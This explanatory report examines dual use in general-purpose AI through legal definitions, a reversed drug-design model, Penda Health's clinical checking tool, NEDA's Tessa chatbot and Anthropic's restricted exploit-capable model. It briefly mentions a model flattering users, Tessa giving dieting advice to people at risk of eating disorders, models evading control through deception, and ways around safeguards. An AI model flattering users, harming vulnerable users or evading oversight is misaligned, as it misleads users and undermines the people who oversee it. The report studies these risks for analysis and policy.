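# Dual use and the motives behind general-purpose AI: helpful, self-interested and malicious deployment

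## What dual use means and how motives differ

A general-purpose AI system can perform a wide range of tasks on request. The best-known kind is the chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous quantity of it. People use these systems to check a diagnosis, write an advertisement, look for flaws in software, forge a letter from a bank or sort intelligence for an army. These tasks share much of the same underlying skill, so a system that can summarise a patient's file is equally able to summarise a stolen file.

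A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term has long been used in export control, where it has a more specific meaning, and it fits general-purpose AI rather awkwardly.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose *model*, the trained program at the core of a general-purpose AI system, by its range of abilities rather than a particular purpose. In the wording that Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces, the model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks.

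The purposes come from the people and organisations around the model. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and makes it available. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in a product, service or operation. The user is the person who gives the system requests. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own model. If a clinic buys access to that model and uses it to build a tool for its nurses, OpenAI is the provider, the clinic is the deployer and each nurse is a user. Patients have none of these roles, but mistakes can harm them.

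*Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) describes a handful of well-resourced providers, potentially thousands of applications running on their models, and hundreds of millions of people using them. According to the paper, a flaw in one model can therefore turn up in thousands of products. The same is true of any ability that a developer or user would like to abuse.

### Civilian and military, beneficial and harmful

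In export control, dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement, recognised by 42 countries, on trade in such items. Governments keep lists of controlled items, and companies must apply for a licence to ship a listed item abroad.

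In its broader sense, "dual use" means that a technology can be used for good or harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and companies including OpenAI, gives both this meaning and the civilian-military one. It treats "beneficial and harmful ends" as the wider category, with civilian and military uses inside it. Strictly, the two distinctions are independent. A fraudster who has a chatbot write letters to pensioners is causing harm, but the use is civilian. If an army uses the same chatbot to plan food deliveries after an earthquake, few people would call that military use harmful.

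In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define dual use more narrowly for research on language technology, as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts (code, data, models) whose makers had no harmful intent. Reuse is malicious when it serves to harm people, particularly marginalised groups. The definition excludes unintended side effects, such as machine translation that renders men and women unequally. It also excludes work whose main use is harmful from the start, such as, in their view, software that predicts which offenders will commit another crime. Many people who build such software would dispute that its main use is harmful, which shows how heavily the definition depends on a judgement about what a tool is mainly for.

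Kaffee and colleagues developed the definition through a survey. They first offered researchers a looser version, in which dual use covers any task that someone can intentionally use for a harmful secondary purpose. Of the respondents, 56% agreed with it, but most also found it vague and wanted to know what "task" and "harmful" meant. In the same survey, 77% considered dual use at least somewhat important to their own research, and 46% thought about it often or always. Just under a third, the largest group, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Only 48 people completed the questionnaire, nearly all of them in Europe and North America, so the percentages are rough.

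This definition is hard to apply to chatbots because it requires a harmful purpose *besides* the primary one. A translation program has a primary purpose, but it is much less clear what the primary purpose of a general-purpose system is, and without one, no other purpose can be called secondary. Still, the definition has the advantage over the other two of separating the intent of the people who make a thing from the intent of the people who reuse it.

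### The American legal definition and its fate

For a little over a year the United States had a legal definition of a "dual-use foundation model". (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many purposes.) President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, set out these conditions:

- The developer trained the model on broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts and needs no human labels.
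- The model has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- The model is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- The model performs at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or else somebody could easily modify it to do so.

Three examples illustrated the last condition. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might evade human control through deception.

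Despite the term "dual use", the order's definition left out beneficial uses. Its drafters seem to have assumed that a model with so many applications would have good ones. A model met the definition even if its provider released it with safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use, such as refusals, monitoring, account bans or restricted access. This makes sense given the condition about easy modification, because removing a model's refusals leaves its abilities intact. The definition therefore covered everything a model could do, including what the finished product would not permit.

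Under the order, companies developing such models had to report their training plans and how they protected the models to the federal government. President Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) formally notified Congress in March. The phrase "dual-use foundation models" remained in federal use for a few weeks after the revocation. NIST, the federal standards agency, kept the second draft of its misuse guidance open for public comment until 15 March, as announced in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

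A narrower category has since taken its place. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 introduced the "covered frontier model", which agencies are to identify using classified tests of its cyber capabilities. Companies that choose to participate give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the order as treating advanced AI as a potential dual-use tool, and compares such AI with the sensors, lasers and avionics that the Wassenaar Arrangement covers. Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown.

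The EU's AI Act regulates some of the same risks but does not use the term "dual-use" for AI models, as the Centre for Future Generations points out. The Centre also explains why older export controls are a poor fit for AI. Control lists name particular items with particular uses, and nobody can draw up such a list for a system whose full range of abilities is hard even to test. The Wassenaar rules and their European counterpart also exempt software that is "generally available to the public", which on its face includes a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone.

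### Why generality brings dual use

Brundage and colleagues argued in 2018 that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", because it automates tasks that require intelligence, and only some of those tasks are benign. They concluded that researchers may not be able to simply avoid work that others could put to harmful use, though they allowed that particular lines of research may call for special caution.

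Many tasks are themselves dual-use, so a developer can't always separate benign tasks to automate from harmful ones to leave out. Brundage and colleagues give the example of examining software for vulnerabilities, which is the same work up to the moment of discovery whether the person wants to repair the flaw or use it to break in. They also give the example of a delivery drone, which does not need to differ much whether it carries parcels or explosives.

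Even when two tasks differ, the skills behind them carry over. A model that learns to write a clear, friendly reminder about a hospital appointment has learned most of what it needs to write a convincing message from a fake hospital, so nobody has to train it for that. A developer can sometimes leave a dangerous function out of a specialised program. This is harder with a general-purpose model because the dangerous function often combines ordinary skills, such as tone, grammar and knowledge of how hospitals write, and removing those would ruin the model for everyone else.

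AI can also make tasks cheaper. Brundage and colleagues call a system "efficient" if, once trained, it completes a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it complete many more instances of the task. Facial recognition is both, since a developer who has built it once can run it on many camera feeds for far less than the wages of human watchers. They also give the example of fraud. A scammer who researches each victim and writes each a personal message succeeds more often than one who sends everybody the same text, but the research takes skilled labour, so scammers have had to choose between quality and quantity. Automation weakens that trade-off, and a scammer might not even need to speak the victim's language. Automation could equally help a clinic that would like to write to each of its patients personally but has never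 had the staff.

Software also spreads more easily than hardware. Brundage and colleagues observed that outsiders often reproduced new AI algorithms within days or weeks, and that researchers' habit of publishing their code made this easier. They also expected automation to make some people more willing to attack, because an attacker need not be present or look at the victim.

The last reason, and perhaps the hardest to overcome, is that the purpose of a request usually can't be determined from its text. Suppose a user pastes in a page of code and asks where its weaknesses are. The user may own the code, be a student, or have stolen it, and the request can be identical in all three cases. A provider can look for other evidence, such as the account's history or a suspicious pattern across many requests, but liars can invent an innocent explanation and honest users often give none. Refusing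 every request that could serve a bad purpose would mean refusing most security engineers, and granting every request that could serve a good one would mean helping most intruders.

General-purpose AI is comparable to human intelligence in the range of ends it can serve, but the comparison is weaker elsewhere. The properties that Brundage and colleagues list are mostly ways in which an AI system differs from a clever employee. Nobody can copy an employee a thousand times overnight, and an employee whose boss asks for help with a crime may walk out and later testify. Providers train models to refuse, which partly restores this safeguard, but a refusal that works for the average user must also work against one who rewrites the request forty times.

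The opposite objection is that the argument applies too broadly. If AI is dual-use because intelligence is, then so are literacy and arithmetic, and a label that fits everything doesn't help a regulator decide where to look. That seems right, and it explains why lawmakers who adopt the term add a threshold, as the 2023 order did by requiring a serious risk. The broad meaning still explains why the problem exists.

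### A drug-design model with its goal reversed

The most widely discussed demonstration of dual use in AI involved a specialised model. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference on the security implications of new science. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how AI for drug design could go wrong. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides by the company's chief executive (Ekins), reproduces the opening of the resulting 2022 paper. The researchers had spent decades trying to improve human health, and they wrote of possible misuse, "The thought had never previously struck us".

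The company had a model that proposed new molecules as candidate medicines. Its objective, the score that guides its search, normally rewarded a predicted effect against a disease and penalised predicted toxicity. For the exercise, the team changed the objective to reward toxicity. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms that nobody made any of them. The team withheld the details, and Ekins recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. In his slides, he still asks whether the work should have been published at all.

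The team's toxicity figures were predictions, and without laboratory work nobody knows how many of the 40,000 molecules would have behaved as predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later scholarly review, rightly emphasizes that the experiment showed how easily somebody could redirect a model built for therapy. That finding holds even if the particular molecules would not have worked.

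Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm overdone, calling the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" given that the world already has enough of them. The objection concerns uplift, which is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than without it. An attacker who can already choose among known poisons may gain little from a longer list. The paper that reported the experiment took the risk more seriously and criticised poor regulation of the later steps between designing a substance and making it. The experiment is strong evidence that redirection is easy, but it did not test those later steps, so it is weak evidence about how much a real attacker would gain.

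The drug-design model is instructive for general-purpose systems because its objective determined its purpose. Changing that purpose meant changing the objective, which required access to the software and people who understood it, and the company had both. An outsider with neither could perhaps have used the model to design medicines, but not for anything else.

A general-purpose model is different because the user sets its purpose with each request. A user can move it from a helpful task to a harmful one by asking for something else, without altering the model. Only a few specialists at the drug company could redirect their system, but anyone with an account can redirect a general-purpose model. A chatbot still won't necessarily do a weapons chemist's work for anyone who asks, since its ability varies from task to task and providers put safeguards around the most dangerous ones. But these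 safeguards now have to restrict misuse, as ordinary control over the software did in the specialised case. Maham and Küspert list the ways around them: find a model that lacks safeguards, bypass the ones a model has, take an openly released model, or use a stolen or leaked one.

### Motive and intent

We can sort uses of AI by the aims of the people involved. These aims may be benevolent, as when a charity wants a clinic to make fewer mistakes; self-interested, as when a shop wants its chatbot to sell more shoes; or malicious, as when a gang wants to rob a hospital. These labels are convenient, but they combine two questions that have different answers.

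Motive is what an actor hopes to gain or achieve, which may be the good of others, the actor's own advantage, or someone's harm. Intent concerns whether the actor seeks a harm, as an end or as a means, foresees it and goes ahead anyway, or does not foresee it. "Benevolent" and "self-interested" describe motives, but "malicious", as most people use the word, describes intent, so the three do not form a single scale.

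An extortionist who steals a hospital's records and threatens to publish them wants money, as does the owner of a shoe shop. The two belong in different categories because the extortionist's plan depends on the threat of harm. The hospital pays to avoid that harm, so without the threat the extortionist would earn nothing.

A firm might tune its chatbot to keep people talking, even though its own researchers warn that some lonely customers will talk to it all night. Like an extortionist, the firm wants money, but its plan would work as well without the harm, or better, since customers who sleep are likely to keep their subscriptions. The firm foresees the harm and accepts it without wanting it. This differs from extortion but may still be very blameworthy, and criminal law often punishes people for harms they knowingly caused without desiring them.

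Benevolent actors fall across the same range. A charity may give nurses a tool that makes errors the charity had no reason to expect. A health ministry may roll out the same tool knowing that it will mislead a few patients, because it expects the tool to save many more. An army that uses AI to choose targets may intend harm as a means of protecting its own civilians. Wanting harm for its own sake is probably the rarest motive, though it is the one that the word "malicious" first brings to mind.

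Malicious use is best understood as use in which harm to someone is either the purpose or the chosen means, which includes crime for profit. Brundage and colleagues come close to this definition, counting as malicious any practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They judge harm from the victim's point of view, so a good cause doesn't exempt an attacker. They exclude unintentional problems such as algorithmic bias, and Kaffee and colleagues likewise exclude unintended secondary harms. Each exclusion is reasonable for its paper's purpose, but a good deal of commercial AI falls between the attacker who wants the harm and the engineer who never thought of it.

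Self-interested design means building or tuning a system to serve its owner where the owner's interest diverges from the user's or the public's. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards the owner's most profitable shoes is a mild case. Misuse means using a system outside the purpose for which its provider presents it, and it can be innocent, as when someone gets a coding assistant to write a birthday poem. Self-interested design is not misuse, because the system does what its owner built it to do.

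Intent is often easier than motive to establish from outside, because a dated memo can show whether a company's directors had been warned, while outsiders can only guess what they wanted. Because intent depends on what the company knew, it can also change while the product and the motive stay the same. A company may release a chatbot in good faith, without foreseeing a certain harm. If it reads complaints about that harm and keeps selling the chatbot unchanged, it now foresees and accepts the harm.

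Judging motives is harder with general-purpose systems because one system usually involves several actors, each with their own motives. The drug-design case involved two parties, the well-meaning company and an imagined successor with worse aims, and Kaffee and colleagues' distinction between the intent of making and the intent of reuse handles that well. A chatbot in daily service has a provider, many deployers and a great many users, who may want quite different things from the same conversation. Kaffee and colleagues mention an online mental-health company that used ChatGPT to respond to people seeking advice and support. The provider wanted customers. The company may have wanted to help more people, to spend less on each of them, or both. The people who wrote in wanted comfort, and Kaffee and colleagues question whether they had given informed consent to getting it from a machine.

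## A chatbot model as a safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, and since 2024 it has used OpenAI's models to check its clinicians' work. Clinicians examine patients and type notes as usual, and a tool called AI Consult shows them a warning if the model finds a probable mistake. Patients never talk to the model. The tool's stated aim is safer care, and researchers have published several studies of how well it works.

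Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a supervised one-year internship and who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She opened a yellow warning from the tool about his fast heart rate, listened to his chest and heard a whoosh. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice useful about half the time and says it is rarely wrong.

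### When a warning appears and who decides

Penda's first version, in February 2024, had a button that clinicians could press for a second opinion. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes with a key field in the electronic record: the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. The record software sends everything typed so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI also used in ChatGPT. The model returns a colour,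 a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a serious risk and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

After a red warning the clinician can change the plan or leave it as it is. If the plan changes, the check runs again.

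Penda adapted the model by writing a long set of instructions rather than retraining it. The instructions cover Kenyan diseases and guidelines, what Penda's clinics can and can't do, and examples of each colour. In early tests the model returned red too often for incomplete patient histories. Clinicians who see too many alarms begin to ignore them, so Penda loosened that threshold but kept red for missing vital signs. AI Consult's medical purpose thus comes mostly from its instructions, and Penda could switch to another company's model without rebuilding the tool.

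### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, so 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. For those without it, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged.

The headline figure is 39,849 visits, but the paper's group counts add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits for the group with the tool, while the paper gives 20,589, so someone seems to have swapped two digits. The error does not affect the results.

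A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know that the study was about a tool or which clinicians had it. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment each from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Korom and colleagues treated the first month as a settling-in period and took their main results from March and April. The table gives the reduction in errors relative to clinicians without the tool.

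| Type of error | First month | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, chance could explain the figures for diagnosis and treatment. The later figures are less likely to be due to chance, and correspond to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

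In between, Penda had made the software faster and begun actively pressing clinicians to use it. Managers noticed that clinicians with the tool were leaving red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the warnings. They sent coaches, chose a champion in each clinic and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

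The benefit to patients is much less clear. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. Only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The reported reductions imply that the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients reached by phone felt better within eight days. Most of these errors evidently did not stop patients from recovering. Some, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, may still have mattered in ways that a phone call would miss.

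The error scores also have weaknesses. When two physicians scored the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance would predict about whether it contained an error. They also judged visits from the written record, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write longer notes, which can make the same care look better. Korom and colleagues raise a related worry about the AI models they also used as graders, whose scores showed larger improvements in treatment than the physicians' scores did.

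### The later trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost at once. Between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They published the trial in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or hospital care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in, and a third decided if they disagreed.

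Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The groups had different mixes of clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Michigan Public reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

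The trial does not rule out a small benefit, because it could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors and the chief AI officer of PATH, the health nonprofit that sponsored it, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The notes improved again, and clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But they were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, or to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of these cases, and the panel considered their response unjustified in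 most cases. Because clinicians so often didn't fully follow the advice, even a very accurate model could have achieved only limited results in these clinics.

### Evidence of benevolence

Penda and OpenAI both had reasons to want good results. The 2025 paper has authors from both organisations. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who scored the visits. The later trial was more independent because the Gates Foundation paid for it and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. Still, two of its authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool.

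The firm behind Penda's record software, Easy Clinic, also stood to gain. In *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics*, Marita (2025) credits Easy Clinic with developing AI Consult and wrongly says that *Nature Medicine* had published the 2025 study.

None of this shows that the stated aims were insincere, but any company selling a medical product would state the same ones. Better evidence has to come from what the organisations did when acting benevolently meant giving something up.

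The money they spent is weak evidence of good motives. In the trial, the model cost about four US cents per patient, and a company that hopes to sell to hospitals would have a commercial reason to fund a study in clinics. By October 2026 OpenAI was offering verified US professionals a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results*. This may be generous, but giving a product away is also a common way to win a market. Other people also bore some of the burden. Patients faced the risk of bad advice, and in the 2025 study the median visit took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without, though the trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

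Whether an organisation reports its failures is more informative, and Penda does this well. The 2025 paper reports the inconclusive patient results, quotes clinicians' complaints and describes two deaths. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose case set off several red warnings that were hidden because the clinician did not have the tool. The other was a baby with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The model recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warning, because the pop-ups were unreliable in those first weeks. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. OpenAI's announcement includes that finding and the inconclusive patient results but omits the deaths.

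Penda's staff also helped to write a less flattering study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get the model's advice, and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians had wholly or partly followed 67 of these, but follow-up found no patient who was harmed as a result. Penda's own audit of 100 cases with that version had found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be less than one in a thousand, so the auditors were probably applying a more lenient standard. Penda's willingness to help publish the higher figure is better evidence of its good faith than the audit was.

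The hardest test of an organisation's motives is whether it helps people when doing so reduces its revenue. Penda's clinics have their own pharmacies, and Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9% against 12.3%). A clinic that cared only about keeping customers might therefore hand out the antibiotics they expect. AI Consult discourages unnecessary prescriptions, and in the trial average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient. This is modest evidence that Penda's motives are good, since the sums are small and nobody knows what Penda would do if they were large.

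OpenAI did not have to choose between helping patients and earning money, because it earns more when Penda uses the model more. Those aims did conflict in ChatGPT, where OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users. The Kenyan case therefore can't show how OpenAI would act if its interests conflicted with those of patients.

### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

A good aim led to a much worse result at the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity that withdrew its chatbot Tessa in May 2023. University researchers had built Tessa with NEDA's funding to help prevent eating disorders. It led users through eight ten-minute conversations, and *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* notes that the programme reduced concerns about weight and shape among American women at risk. According to The Wall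 Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), the researchers wrote Tessa's answers in advance, and NEDA put it on its website in February 2022 for visitors at risk. A company called Cass ran the software for free.

Later that year Cass added a feature that let its chatbots compose new answers with generative AI. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract allowed this. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity and it would not have agreed.

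In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the replies suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Rauws said that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that the answer recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Even if so, the advice was wrong for the people NEDA serves. Many people could read it without harm, but a focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder.

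NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's account, then deleted its statement, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). It took Tessa down within a day of receiving her screenshots. Thompson said in a statement carried by The Washington Times (2023) that more than 2,500 people had used the chatbot by then. Many of those who received dieting tips that week were testing Tessa after reading about it. Nobody seems to have counted how many vulnerable users had received similar advice or recorded how it affected them.

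One warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa was telling her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this advice came from the prewritten script, but the lead researcher denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, though Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA had reason to foresee the trouble months before Maxwell's test, though its motive had not changed.

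That motive was disputed. NEDA was closing its human helpline at the time. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, attributes the closure to rising demand and legal liability, while former staff accused NEDA of union-busting. Even if NEDA meant well, its intentions did not stop Tessa from giving dieting advice. The evidence for Tessa came from a trial of prewritten answers, and it no longer applied once Cass let the software compose its own. No clinician checked the new answers before users read them. Penda's clinicians, by contrast, could reject the model's advice, and Penda tried its new version with half of them while monitoring the output.

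The reduction in treatment errors at Penda's clinics rose from 4% to 13% only after Penda sped up the software and coached its staff. Penda wanted safer care as much in February 2025 as in March, so its good intentions don't explain why its clinicians made fewer errors. A chain that cared only about avoiding lawsuits could have made the same changes.

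## Models that find software flaws, released first to defenders

Unlike a tool that catches prescribing errors, a tool that catches software errors is very useful to criminals, because they can use the same errors to break in. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting such errors that the company would not offer it to the public. Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 organisations that run or maintain important software, in an arrangement it called Project Glasswing.

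### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make a program do things its owner would not allow. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, and a patch is the repair. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many video services rely on. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

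*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers ran the search. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Many copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those it had rated most promising, and a final copy filtered out trivial findings. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

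The bigger change was in exploits. The team asked the models for working exploits of flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, produced two in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. These ran against a test version without some of Firefox's protections, so they would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer. In a second test, on about a thousand open-source projects, the researchers scored the worst crash each model could cause on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

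Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically to find or exploit software flaws. They attribute these abilities to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches. The model also helped beginners a lot. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

Outside testers broadly agreed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the same tests showed the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

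The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit-building, and estimated in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. Companies in the project recorded far more flaws after April, but they had probably also begun spending far more on the search. When the model examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

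### Where repair and attack diverge

As Brundage and colleagues observed, attackers and defenders do the same work until they find a flaw. Both then need proof that the flaw is real. An attacker needs it before relying on the flaw, and a defender needs it to convince the maintainer responsible for the code, who may already be receiving many worthless AI-written reports. A working exploit is the best proof, so building one can be defensive work. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it was so good at exploits.

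Defenders and attackers differ in what they do after finding a flaw. The defender reports the flaw privately, the maintainer releases a patch, and users install it. The attacker keeps the flaw secret, adapts the exploit to a particular target and uses it without the system owner's permission. Companies also pay penetration testers to break into their systems in much the same way, so what separates a test from an attack is the owner's permission.

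Allowing searches for flaws but blocking exploits would stop penetration testers and make it harder to tell real flaws from false alarms. Since a request seldom reveals its purpose, Anthropic chose to check who was asking. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's ability to build complete exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

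### Who got access

Anthropic's eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations joined them. They could scan their own code and open-source code, and test their own systems. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and offered participants up to $100 million of free use. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

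Anthropic said it gave defenders the model first because other companies would soon have similar ones. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the end, though they concede that attackers could have the advantage until then. They compare the model with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now a standard way to protect open-source software.

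In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the project's expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026).

In October the company merged Glasswing with a separate programme for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include a successor model, Claude Mythos 5.1. A Korean forum's summary of the terms, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains what the first two are for:

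- Defense Access covers monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and simulated attacks. Only organisations can apply.
- Specialized Access is the tier to which existing Glasswing members move.

Anthropic blocks fewer requests in higher tiers but asks for more proof of identity and tighter security. All participants must accept that Anthropic retains their data.

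By then Anthropic had also put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale, with safeguards that block most cyber work. In its system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that both match or exceed the cyber performance of Mythos 5, which was itself slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. Outsiders had no access to such a model in April, but now they do, so protection depends on the safeguards working. The safeguards also block some honest programmers, and Anthropic says it is still working to reduce these errors.

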